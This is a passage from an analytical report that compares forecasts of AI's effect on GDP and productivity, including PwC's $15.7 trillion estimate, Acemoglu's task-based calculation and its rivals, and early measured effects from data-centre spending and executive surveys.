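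Some of the data behind the elasticities were sparse. PwC used one country to represent each region, and Argentina, which represented Latin America, had 12 observations. For South Korea, which represented the developed economies of Asia, the main table gives a national elasticity of 0.50 and the appendix gives 0.83. PwC used its best estimate for each industry even where the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and replaced negative estimates with zero. The first choice is defensible, since a best estimate is usually a better guess than zero. But the two choices together bias the total upwards, because estimates that are too high by chance are kept, while some that are too low are raised to zero.

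PwC made some allowance for slow adoption. It assumed adoption would take longer in regions with low scores on the Global Innovation Index, a ranking that covers regulation, infrastructure and skills. It also modelled adoption over time as the average of a straight line and a standard S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

### What the general-equilibrium model does

A general-equilibrium model is a set of equations for a whole economy, in which households, firms and governments buy from and sell to one another and prices adjust until everything produced has a buyer. An economist sets up the equations to match real data, then changes one input, such as productivity in one industry, and solves them again. The difference between the two solutions is the estimated effect of the change.

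If AI lets builders put up a house in fewer hours, for instance, houses become cheaper. Builders order more bricks and insurance, households spend some of what they save on other things, and some building workers move to other jobs. Economists use these models to capture such effects, which adding up the hours saved on building sites would miss. PwC's model divides the world into seven regions and seven industries, and uses production and trade tables for 2011.

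AI's effect on productivity is one of the numbers the economists put into the model, which then calculates how that change would spread through the economy. The model therefore cannot show whether AI raises productivity by 5% or by 50%. PwC acknowledges that economists have checked very few such models against what later happened. In its 2025 methodology, the firm also says that these models assume smooth adjustment and do not capture sudden breaks such as economic crises.

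PwC then compared the result with its $114 trillion baseline for 2030. The baseline projects historical trends in population, capital and technology forward, and some of the past growth in technology came from AI. PwC meant to count only AI adopted from 2017 onwards, and assumed its effect would be larger than the earlier trend. It conceded it could not say exactly how much of the gain was additional to historical growth. Some of the $15.7 trillion may therefore already be in the $114 trillion.

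### Why most of the 2030 gain comes from consumers

PwC attributes $6.6 trillion of the gain in 2030 to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to consumer demand for better and more varied products. This demand alone adds little to GDP, because households can't spend much more unless their real incomes rise. In the model, the extra demand also raises profits and attracts new firms, whose competition pushes prices down. Households can then afford more on the same income, and most of the $9.1 trillion comes from this fall in prices.

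The $9.1 trillion is 58% of the total, yet PwC has also said that 45% of the gains come from product enhancements. Both figures come from the same model run, but the 58% is for 2030 alone, while the 45% covers all the gains from 2017 to 2030. Gains from products arrive late because new firms take years to enter a market. Productivity gains come earlier and level off after about 2025.

The demand channel is the least tested part of the estimate. PwC believed it was the first to model this channel for AI, so it had no earlier result to compare with. The inputs came from a survey of what people say they would pay and from the judgement of PwC's staff. The fall in prices also depends on new firms being able to enter the market as easily as they can today. PwC warned that this might not hold if a few companies kept exclusive control of data, but it did not calculate how that would change the $9.1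 trillion.

It did test three other changes:

| Change to the assumptions | Gain in 2030 | Share of baseline GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None (main scenario) | $15.7 trillion | 13.8% |
| Benefit from product quality 35% smaller | $15.2 trillion | 13.3% |
| Adoption starts later, then catches up | $14.2 trillion | 12.5% |
| Adoption takes ten years longer | $11.2 trillion | 9.8% |

PwC took these results as support for its estimate and called $11.2 trillion the minimum across its scenarios. The test of product quality is less reassuring than it looks. Quality accounts for roughly half of the $9.1 trillion, so cutting it by 35% should remove about $1.6 trillion if the effect is proportional, but the total fell by only $0.5 trillion. PwC attributes this to less distinctive products being easier to trade between regions, which makes up for part of the loss. That may be how the equations work, but it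 means a side effect on trade offset most of a large cut in AI's benefits. PwC did not vary the personalisation premium, the productivity elasticities or the predictions of job automation, because it considered its work on them already sound.

### China's share of the total

PwC's gains are far from evenly spread. China and North America receive almost 70% of the total.

| Region | Gain from productivity (% of GDP) | Gain from products (% of GDP) | Total (% of GDP) | Total in dollars |
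|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.3 | 12.8 | 26.1 | $7.0 trillion |
| North America | 6.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 | $3.7 trillion |
| Southern Europe | 4.1 | 7.5 | 11.5 | $0.7 trillion |
| Developed Asia | 3.9 | 6.5 | 10.4 | $0.9 trillion |
| Northern Europe | 2.3 | 7.6 | 9.9 | $1.8 trillion |
| Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets | 1.1 | 4.5 | 5.6 | $1.2 trillion |
| Latin America | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.4 | $0.5 trillion |

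China's productivity gain is about $3.6 trillion, more than half of the world's $6.6 trillion, and it depends heavily on the elasticity of 0.94. PwC attributes this elasticity to China's low starting point, since a country far behind the leaders gains more from each new machine. But China was also reforming and industrialising rapidly between 1997 and 2015. PwC's economists removed each industry's steady trend from the data, which only partly solves the problem because it would not remove the effect of reforms that raised investment and productivity in the same years. One of PwC's own statistical tests rejected the form of the Chinese equation at the 1% level, and the firm replied that its models were only approximations. If China had North America's elasticity and the GDP effect shrank in proportion, the world total would fall by about $1.6 trillion.

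PwC also had no estimates of job automation for China, so it used South Korea's.

PwC had too little data to model any AI adoption in Africa, Oceania and the remaining Asian markets, a group that includes India. The group's entire 5.6% gain comes from trade with countries that do adopt AI. Latin America, which adopts AI in the model, gains slightly less. PwC gives the omission as a reason its total may be too low, which is fair for India. But if regions without AI gain about as much as one with it, the model's results depend heavily on its assumptions about trade.

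### McKinsey's and Accenture's routes

*Notes from the AI frontier*, published in 2018 by McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, bases its estimate on company behaviour and simulates how quickly companies adopt AI. Adoption again follows an S-curve, so most of the gain arrives in the later years. In the average simulation, about 70% of companies use at least one of five types of AI by 2030, but fewer than half have fully absorbed all five. The institute also subtracts transition costs.

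McKinsey estimates that AI will add about $13 trillion, or 16%, to GDP by 2030, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2018). That percentage is higher than PwC's 14%, even though the dollar figure is smaller, because McKinsey measures the gain against the 2018 economy. Against PwC's baseline for 2030, $13 trillion is about 11%.

The consultancy Accenture had published a larger estimate in 2016. According to PwC's technical report, Accenture forecast that by 2035 AI would make US GDP 35% larger and raise annual US growth from 2.6% to 4.6%. Accenture adapted a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson and treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital. About 17 of the 35 percentage points come from AI that does work by itself, 14 from AI that makes existing workers and machines more effective, and less than 4 from faster innovation. Accenture assumed that AI would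 replace half of the labour that it technically could, and that total employment would stay constant in the long run.

| Estimate | Gain | Measured against | What sets the pace of adoption | Largest source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, 2016 | $8.3 trillion (35%), US only, by 2035 | US GDP in 2035 without AI | Each country's capacity to absorb technology | AI as a new factor of production |
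| PwC, 2017 | $15.7 trillion (14%), world, by 2030 | World GDP in 2030 without new AI | S-curve, slower in less innovative regions | Better and more varied products |
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2018 | $13 trillion (16%), world, by 2030 | World GDP in 2018 | Simulated decisions by companies | Automation of labour |

Wladawsky-Berger found it noteworthy that McKinsey and PwC reached similar totals from different data and methods. Agreement between independent estimates is some evidence for them, but these two agree only on the total. McKinsey gets up to about $9 trillion from automating labour and about $6 trillion from new products and services, before subtracting costs. PwC has almost the reverse, with $6.6 trillion from productivity and $9.1 trillion from products. McKinsey's figure for products is a third lower than PwC's, and PwC's figure for productivity is more than a quarter lower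 than McKinsey's for labour, so at least one of them is wrong about each. Much of the similarity between the totals may be due to chance.

Other estimates from the same years were far from both. In a 2016 study funded by Facebook, the consultancy Analysis Group put AI's worldwide impact at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, according to PwC's survey of earlier work. That averages less than $300 billion a year. In an earlier study, McKinsey expected automation to add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points to annual growth for 50 years. It did not say there whether this included normal productivity growth or came on top of it, so the number is nearly impossible to compare with the others.

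### A McKinsey estimate that has come due

Forecasts for 2030 cannot be checked yet, but McKinsey made a similar estimate for 2025. In 2013, McKinsey Global Institute's *Disruptive technologies* put the potential impact of 12 technologies at $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year by 2025. Of this, $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion would come from automating knowledge work, meaning the use of software for tasks that require judgement or a grasp of loosely worded instructions.

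The institute estimated that such software could do the work of 110 million to 140 million full-time employees. Dividing the dollar range by these numbers gives just under $48,000 per employee. The dollar range covers the value of the labour but not any improvement in the quality of the work. It measures economic potential, including benefits that users receive without paying for them, so it is not a forecast of sales or GDP.

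No statistical agency measures that quantity, but it can be compared with what customers spent. By Gartner's count, companies and consumers spent $327 billion in 2025 on AI models, development platforms, data and software. They would have had to gain about $16 for every dollar spent to reach even the bottom of McKinsey's range. Benefits that consumers don't pay for are far too small to make up the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued them at $116 billion a year in the United States in July 2025. Economists who look for AI's effect on measured output have also found far less than $5 trillion a year. McKinsey's range was almost certainly too high for 2025, and probably several times too high.

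The institute was more accurate about the technology. Chatbots that could handle loosely worded requests across many kinds of office work did arrive, but only in late 2022. McKinsey's figure required such software to be in widespread use by 2025, which left companies three years to reorganise around it. PwC and McKinsey had to make the same kind of guess about adoption for 2030, and in PwC's tests a ten-year delay lowered the estimate more than any other change.

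The McKinsey Global Institute called its combined estimate "neither predictive nor comprehensive". In a later article, it omitted that caution and stated that automating knowledge work "will generate" more than $5 trillion in 2025.

### PwC's three futures for 2035

In PwC's 2025 scenarios, the gain by 2035 is 15, 8 or 1 percentage points, depending on trust and cooperation. The highest scenario requires responsible use of AI, clear rules and public trust. In the middle one, countries cooperate less and develop AI along national lines. In the lowest, companies use AI recklessly, and the resulting failures make businesses unwilling to rely on it.

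To estimate adoption, PwC simulated companies with responsible, typical or reckless attitudes to AI. In the best scenario about two-thirds of them are fully responsible, and in the worst about two-thirds do no more than the law requires. The firm's specialists chose these proportions. They also used T-shirt sizes, from extra small to extra large, to grade the links between factors such as trust and investment, with each size twice as strong as the one below. For every ten human tasks that AI takes over, 12 new ones appear in the best scenario, ten in the middle one and eight in the worst.

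The most important input is the assumed productivity gain from adopting AI (33%, 17% or 1%). In the first two scenarios, the GDP gain is almost exactly proportional to it, at 0.45 and 0.47 percentage points for each percentage point of productivity gain. PwC took the assumed gains from research on individual firms, choosing a figure from the top, middle or bottom of the range to suit each scenario. No study has shown that trust and good governance raise a company's productivity gain from 1% to 33%. PwC, which sells advice on responsible AI, assumed that they do.

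PwC also changed its baseline. It took a published projection of world growth and cut it by a fifth, because it believed that about that share of the growth already depended on AI. If the original projection was 40% growth by 2035, the baseline without AI is 32%. Leaving climate effects aside, the middle scenario adds 8 points, which brings growth back to 40%. The middle scenario is therefore roughly what forecasters already expected, and the worst scenario is 7 points below that. PwC took the one-fifth figure from a 2011 publication and acknowledged that nobody knows the true share.

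PwC now considers it plausible that AI will do almost nothing for the world economy, which is a large concession. In 2018 it gave 9.8% of GDP as the minimum gain in 2030. With a baseline of 32% growth, the two lower scenarios it gave in 2025 amount to gains of about 6% and less than 1% in 2035.

PwC defends its estimates of added GDP as conditional on how fast companies adopt AI and how much more productive it makes them, other things being equal. A trade war or a banking crisis could hide the gain without making the calculation wrong. PwC also says that errors in the baseline do not alter the differences between its scenarios. This matters because the 2025 baseline includes a 6.8% reduction for climate damage, taken from a paper that the journal *Nature* has since retracted. The 2017 estimate could also be too low, because it deliberately left out kinds of AI that nobody had yet conceived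 of.

This is a good defence of using the scenarios to plan for different futures, but it doesn't justify quoting $15.7 trillion as what AI will add. PwC itself has not always kept scenarios and predictions separate. Most of the 2018 report says that GDP could be "up to" 14% higher, but a table comparing it with rival studies says that it "will be 14% higher", and the conclusion expresses "strong confidence" in the size of the effect. The business magazine fDi Intelligence reported simply that PwC predicted a 14% boost by 2030. Most academic economists arrive at much smaller totals, and they disagree with the consultancies mainly about the productivity gain used in the calculation.

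## Why economists' estimates differ tenfold

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculated in 2024 that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.7% over ten years. Two months later, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same equation and got 6.8%. Each result comes from multiplying four numbers, not from a model of the world economy like PwC's, so it is fairly easy to see where the two calculations differ.

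### Hulten's theorem

Economists call this method task-based, because it treats the economy as a collection of tasks and asks which of them AI makes cheaper. It relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In words, when one activity gets cheaper, the whole economy gains in proportion to that activity's share of GDP. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and software cuts its cost by 25%. The country can then produce everything it produced before with 0.5% fewer workers and machines, and use the freed ones for something else. As a product:

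TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks.

The analyst doesn't need to trace the effects of cheaper bookkeeping from firm to firm, because the 2% already includes every firm's use of bookkeeping. But the theorem is an approximation for small changes, in an economy where prices roughly match costs. If bookkeeping became almost free, the original 2% would be a poor guide, because firms might buy far more of it or it might shrink to a negligible part of GDP.

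Acemoglu's version splits each of the two factors in two:

TFP gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate × saving in labour costs × labour's share of total costs.

### Acemoglu's inputs

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) took all its inputs from other people's research. Acemoglu explained the choices in an interview with Nathan and Grimberg (2024) in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report. Eloundou and colleagues had rated thousands of work tasks by whether AI could greatly reduce the time they take, and the tasks that qualified accounted for 19.9% of GDP. A study of computer vision, software that interprets images, found that automation would be cost-effective for only 23% of the tasks the technology could do. Multiplying the two figures gives tasks worth 4.6% of GDP.

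For the saving on each task, Acemoglu averaged two experiments. One found a 40% gain on writing tasks and the other a 14% gain in customer service, which gives 27%. He left out a third, in which programmers gained 56%, because they were writing simple routines of a kind on which the AI tool had been extensively trained. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of exposed tasks, so a 27% saving on labour reduces the total cost by about 14.4%. The result is

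4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53%, because some of the affected tasks are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments. An earlier draft had 0.71% before this reduction. Using 57% for labour's share, as Aghion and Bunel do, instead of the roughly 53% implied by the later figure before reduction, would produce about that difference. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which reported the draft figure, called 0.71 percentage points a plausible gain for a single year, whereas Acemoglu meant the whole decade.

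A 0.66% gain over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, so a change this small would be almost impossible to detect. GDP rises somewhat more than TFP, because firms also invest in additional software and machines. Acemoglu put the GDP gain at 0.9% over the decade in the interview, and MIT gives 1.1% to 1.6%.

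### Which input matters most

Doubling any one input to a product doubles the result, so the inputs that matter most are those on which the available studies disagree most. Aghion and Bunel (2024) collected the competing values in *AI and Growth*. The table shows the effect of changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time, then all together.

| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | Alternative | TFP gain over ten years |
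|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | about 53% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four (60%, 50%, 40% and 57%) | | | 6.8% |

The assumed share of tasks that AI affects explains much more of the gap between estimates than the assumed saving on each task. Aghion and Bunel raise Acemoglu's figure for the share from 4.6% to 30%, a factor of 6.5, but raise his figure for the cost saving by a factor of only 1.6. Their estimates of extra annual growth range from 0.07 percentage points, using the most cautious value for every input, to 1.24 percentage points, using the most generous.

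They have a good case on profitability. They argue that the 23% applies at the costs of the time, so using it for the next ten years assumes that AI never gets cheaper. The same computer-vision study found that if costs fell by 22% a year, automating about half of the tasks would be profitable after ten years, and if they fell by 50% a year, about 80% would be. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, which is much faster than either rate. But computing is only part of what a firm pays to automate a task, so even a large fall in its price may not make every task profitable to automate.

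The 60% is harder to defend. It comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that occupations require. Two studies that rated individual tasks found 18.5% and 19.9%. A job can be exposed to AI even if most of its tasks are not. In the 2023 Goldman Sachs report, Hatzius and colleagues found that AI could do some of the work in about two-thirds of US jobs, but only a quarter of all the work. Replacing 60% with 25% in Aghion and Bunel's calculation lowers their estimate from 6.8% to 2.9%, which is still four times Acemoglu's figure.

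Both sides estimated the savings from the same experiments. Goldman's economists averaged all three and got 36%. Aghion and Bunel got 40% because they used the customer service gain after several months, about 25%, instead of the first month's 14%. Workers presumably get better at using a tool with practice, so the later figure seems more suitable for a ten-year estimate.

### Goldman Sachs and the OECD in the same terms

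Hatzius and colleagues started from a US government database that divides work into 39 kinds of activity and grades their difficulty from 1 to 7. They judged that AI could take over 13 of the activities up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. This is how they reached the figure of 25% of work tasks. They assumed that 7% of workers would lose their jobs to AI and that most of these would find new, slightly less productive jobs, while workers who kept their jobs would produce more. On these assumptions, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, or about 15% in total.

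The estimate depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are that AI is assumed to manage. If AI can manage only level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the gain is 0.3 points a year. If it can manage level 6 tasks, such as analysing the cost of medical care in every US hospital, the gain is 2.9 points. The speed of adoption matters nearly as much. Spreading the same gains over 20 years halves the yearly figure, and over 30 years cuts it to a third.

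Joseph Briggs, one of the Goldman economists, later worked out why his estimate was so far from Acemoglu's. Goldman's 15% rise in labour productivity corresponds to a 9.2% rise in TFP, compared with Acemoglu's 0.53%. About half of the 8.7-point gap, 4.3 points, comes from the 23% figure Acemoglu uses to exclude tasks that are not yet profitable to automate. Another 2.4 points come from workers moving to new jobs and tasks, which Acemoglu leaves out, and only 0.3 from the difference in exposure. The rest comes from different assumptions about cost savings and about the output of workers who stay in their jobs.

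The estimates also cover different periods. Acemoglu's is for the next ten years, while Goldman's 9.2% requires full adoption, which Briggs expected to take longer. Goldman's actual forecasts were much more cautious. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* predicted that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034, with no measurable effect before 2027. Briggs calculated that this would make GDP 6.1% higher by 2034 than it would be without AI, after adding back investment that AI diverts from other technologies and allowing for slower growth in a world without it. Comparing that with Acemoglu's 0.9% gives a sevenfold difference, rather than the seventeenfold difference given by Goldman's full 15%.

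Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considered adoption instead of profitability. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), they multiplied three numbers: a 30% gain on each affected task, the share of tasks exposed, and the share of firms using AI in their core business. Exposure is 50% to 80% in fields such as finance and software, and 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. They based their adoption estimates on three historical curves. About 30% of US firms will use AI in their core business by 2034 if it spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60% if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

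If 30% of US tasks are exposed to AI and 30% of firms use it, the product is a TFP gain of 2.7% over ten years. If half of all tasks are exposed and 60% of firms use it, the gain is 9%. Labour productivity rises about one and a half times as much as TFP in these estimates, because firms add equipment. The exposure rates are illustrative, but the resulting labour productivity gains are close to the two ends of the OECD range for the United States, which is 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. The range for Italy and Japan is only 0.2 to 0.8 points, because they have less finance and professional services and their firms adopt AI more slowly.

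| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share of those affected | Cost saving per task | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 14% | 0.66% in ten years |
| OECD method, slow adoption | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 23% | 6.8% in ten years |
| OECD method, fast adoption | 50% | 60% | 30% | 9% in ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 25% | 100% | 37%, including new jobs and tasks | 9.2% after full adoption |

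The largest differences come from guesses about how many tasks AI can do and how soon firms will use it for them. The share of the economy affected runs from 4.6% to 30%, while the saving per task runs from 14% to 37%. Theory also plays some part. The OECD economists apply a 30% saving to offices and computers as well as labour, which nearly doubles the result compared with Acemoglu's treatment, and Goldman's 37% includes gains that the other three leave out. If output rises one and a half times as much as TFP, Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% becomes about 10% of GDP, which is close to what McKinsey expected for 2030.

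Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from earlier technologies rather than from tasks. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, as factories reorganised around electric motors. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% when computers and the internet spread in the late 1990s. If AI has a similar effect, growth will rise by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points for about a decade and then fall back. This estimate is a useful check on the size of the task-based results, but it assumes that AI is among the most important technologies of the past century, and two examples can't show how often promising technologies have had smaller effects.

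### What the equation leaves out

The equation counts only savings on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. His estimate does not include new kinds of work, for example. As Briggs pointed out, about 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. A forecaster who considered only the tasks of 1940 would have missed those occupations.

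Acemoglu replied that new work is "not a law of nature". It depends on which technologies companies choose to build, and in his view they are mostly building AI to replace workers. That is a fair reason not to count on new tasks, but it doesn't justify setting their value at exactly zero. In Briggs's comparison, however, adding new tasks and new jobs raises the estimate much less than dropping the profitability condition does, so including them would not by itself raise Acemoglu's estimate to Goldman's.

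Leaving out research is potentially more serious, because better research could raise growth for as long as it lasts, while cheaper office work raises output once. Acemoglu accepts that AI could transform science over 20 to 30 years, but expects few such changes within ten. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and call their estimate a lower bound for that reason. They add that the effect might be slow to arrive, because AI can propose millions of new materials but somebody still has to make and test them. Other economists model AI that speeds up research and get very different results, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes.

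Acemoglu's inputs also keep AI's abilities close to their 2023 level. When asked about this, he agreed that AI would improve, but doubted that more data and computing power would make it improve quickly. He argued that it was unclear what it would mean for a model to become twice as good at customer service, that good new data might run short, and that a system trained to predict the next word might have inherent limits. Later progress has weakened this reply more than any of his others. AI agents can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, well beyond the writing and customer-service help in the experiments behind his 27%.

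Other omissions make the estimates too high. Firms tend to automate the easiest tasks first, so later savings may be smaller than early ones. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that economists have rarely measured how quickly the gains shrink from one task or firm to the next. It also cites Danish records showing that chatbots have had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours, despite large time savings in experiments. Aghion and Bunel also worry about competition, because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out new firms that would otherwise spread the benefits.

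### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates are mostly well above Acemoglu's. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief have raised their own figures. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) estimated 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they projected up to 0.9 points for the United States, based on 65 industries. They also checked for a Baumol effect, in which the products of industries that AI makes more productive get cheaper and those industries shrink as a share of spending, so slow-growing industries count for more in the total.

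Growth accounting, which works from investment in software, data and other intangible assets instead of tasks, gives a similar answer. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and colleagues expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth and about 0.3 in Europe, according to the abstract of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied Acemoglu's method to Europe in *AI and Productivity in Europe* (2025) and found a modest gain of about 1% over five years, or 0.2 points a year, which is still about three times Acemoglu's yearly rate for the United States.

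Not every forecaster has raised their estimate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's peaks at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, according to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). In Goldman Sachs' 2026 podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, Briggs still expected a 15% gain in labour productivity after full adoption, although he had raised his estimate of the share of workers AI would displace from 7% to 9%.

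Two of the highest new figures need more caution. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year by applying Acemoglu's framework to records of how people use its model Claude. These records cover real work instead of a few experiments. But people turn to Claude for the tasks on which it helps them most, so savings on those tasks probably overstate what AI would save on the rest. Anthropic also has an interest in a high number.

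*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updated Acemoglu's equation for models that keep improving. Based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, it projected that AI would raise productivity on affected tasks by an average of 175% over the decade. It then multiplied the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by 175.1% and by a labour share of 57%, for a gain of about 20%. This treats a rise in productivity as a cost saving, but AI can't save more than 100% of a task's cost. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for each unit of output. Using 64% in the equation reduces the gain to about 7%. The calculation also leaves out Acemoglu's estimate that only 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate. Including it would reduce the gain to 1.7%.

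The same equation gives a rough estimate of what capable agents could add. Acemoglu said in the Goldman podcast that physical tasks make up about half of US work. Suppose AI can do all the non-physical tasks, firms use it for half of them within ten years, and it saves 80% of the labour cost. With labour at 53.5% of total cost, TFP rises by 10.7%, or about 1 percentage point a year. If firms use it for only 23% of the non-physical tasks, the gain is 4.9%. So even very capable agents would raise growth by about a percentage point a year through cheaper office work, and a much larger effect would have to come from robots, new products or faster research. The estimate is also less reliable for a change this large, because the theorem behind the equation is meant for small ones.

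How much of this happens by the mid-2030s depends mainly on adoption. Neil Thompson of MIT, whose group produced the computer-vision study, said in the podcast that capability is only one of several steps. An AI system that gives medical advice, for example, needs access to private records, and a sufficiently reliable system may cost a firm too much to run. Acemoglu thinks most employers are still waiting for dependable products built on AI models, with programming as the main exception because programmers can check the output themselves. He expected net job losses of less than 2% to 4% over five years. He called a breakthrough in combining AI with robots the biggest uncertainty, since it would allow AI to be used in the physical half of the economy.

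### What economists expect

The most detailed recent survey suggests that economists expect a modest increase in growth. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked five groups to forecast AI's progress and its effects on the US economy. The respondents, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026, included 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 members of the public.

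The median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5% in every group. That is 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points higher than government agencies and private forecasters typically expect, which is 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The question was about total growth, so AI may not account for all of the difference. But if it accounts for most of it, the typical respondent expects far more growth from AI than Acemoglu does, and somewhat less than in the OECD's fast scenario. The economy grew by 2.4% in 2025, so growth of 2.5% would be only slightly faster.

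Doubts about the technology don't explain this caution, since the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). The median employee of an AI company expected the same growth rate as the median economist, though one might expect such employees to forecast a boom. Forecasts within each group could still differ widely.

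The researchers also asked respondents to suppose rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, the economists and AI experts expected annual GDP growth of 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). That is one percentage point above their main forecast and only half a point above the average since 1947. They also expected the richest 10% to hold 80% of all wealth and labour force participation to fall to 55%, which would mean roughly 10 million fewer jobs. With fewer people working, output per worker would have to grow considerably faster than GDP, so the 3.5% figure understates the change in productivity that these answers imply.

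## What AI has added to measured output so far

By late 2026 AI had probably raised US GDP by somewhat less than 1%. Most of that came from building data centres and from rising share prices, and the rest from people using AI at work. Construction adds to GDP only while the spending continues, but productivity gains from using AI can last and grow. The trillions that consultancies forecast for 2030 depend almost entirely on people using AI.

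### Data centres and imported chips

Some economists calculated that AI spending produced 39% or 92% of US growth in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Economists at Goldman Sachs later put its contribution at "basically zero". The estimates differ mainly because the economists treat imported chips differently.

An imported chip raises US investment and lowers net exports by the same amount, so it leaves GDP unchanged. Counting only the investment therefore overstates what data centres add to GDP. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of a data centre, and much of it comes from Asia, so imports offset most of the spending.

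The economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the net effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Furman assumed that the US imports about 90% of the computers but only 10% of the construction, which makes imports 75% of the total. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in domestic production. In the model, GDP is also about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been.

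In the model, the Federal Reserve responds with higher interest rates because the economy was already near full employment. Higher rates discourage other investment, which helps offset the extra demand from builders and electricians spending their wages. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has in fact fallen, from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

Rising share prices have added about as much to output as building AI infrastructure has, because shareholders spend part of their gains. Seven companies account for roughly two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, lists this spending by shareholders as one of two ways AI supports the economy. Furman estimates the combined effect of building and share prices at about 0.6% of GDP.

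The building boom and the gains in AI shares can both reverse. If the boom ended and the gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. If building continues at the rate expected for the end of 2026, its contribution levels off at about 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028. Even if building grows by a further 0.5% of GDP each year, its contribution reaches only 0.7%. Furman cautions that these figures come from one model, which leaves out any productivity gain from using AI. He sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

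### What executives report

The broadest evidence on use comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same of employment.

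Executives chose from five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one. The researchers counted every gain below 5% as 2.5% and every gain above 5% as 7.5%, which gives an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. Only 11% of firms reported any effect, so those firms gained about 2.6% on average.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. About 0.9 points of this come from the 12% who expect a gain above 5%, while 60% expect no effect. The survey's categories don't show how far above 5% the larger gains would be, so the overall forecast depends heavily on the average assumed for that group. The 1.4% figure assumes 7.5%. If the group's true average were 15%, the overall figure would be 2.3%.

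In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), US workers expect a smaller productivity gain from AI than US executives do (0.9% versus 2.3%). Workers also expect 0.5% more jobs, while executives expect 1.2% fewer.

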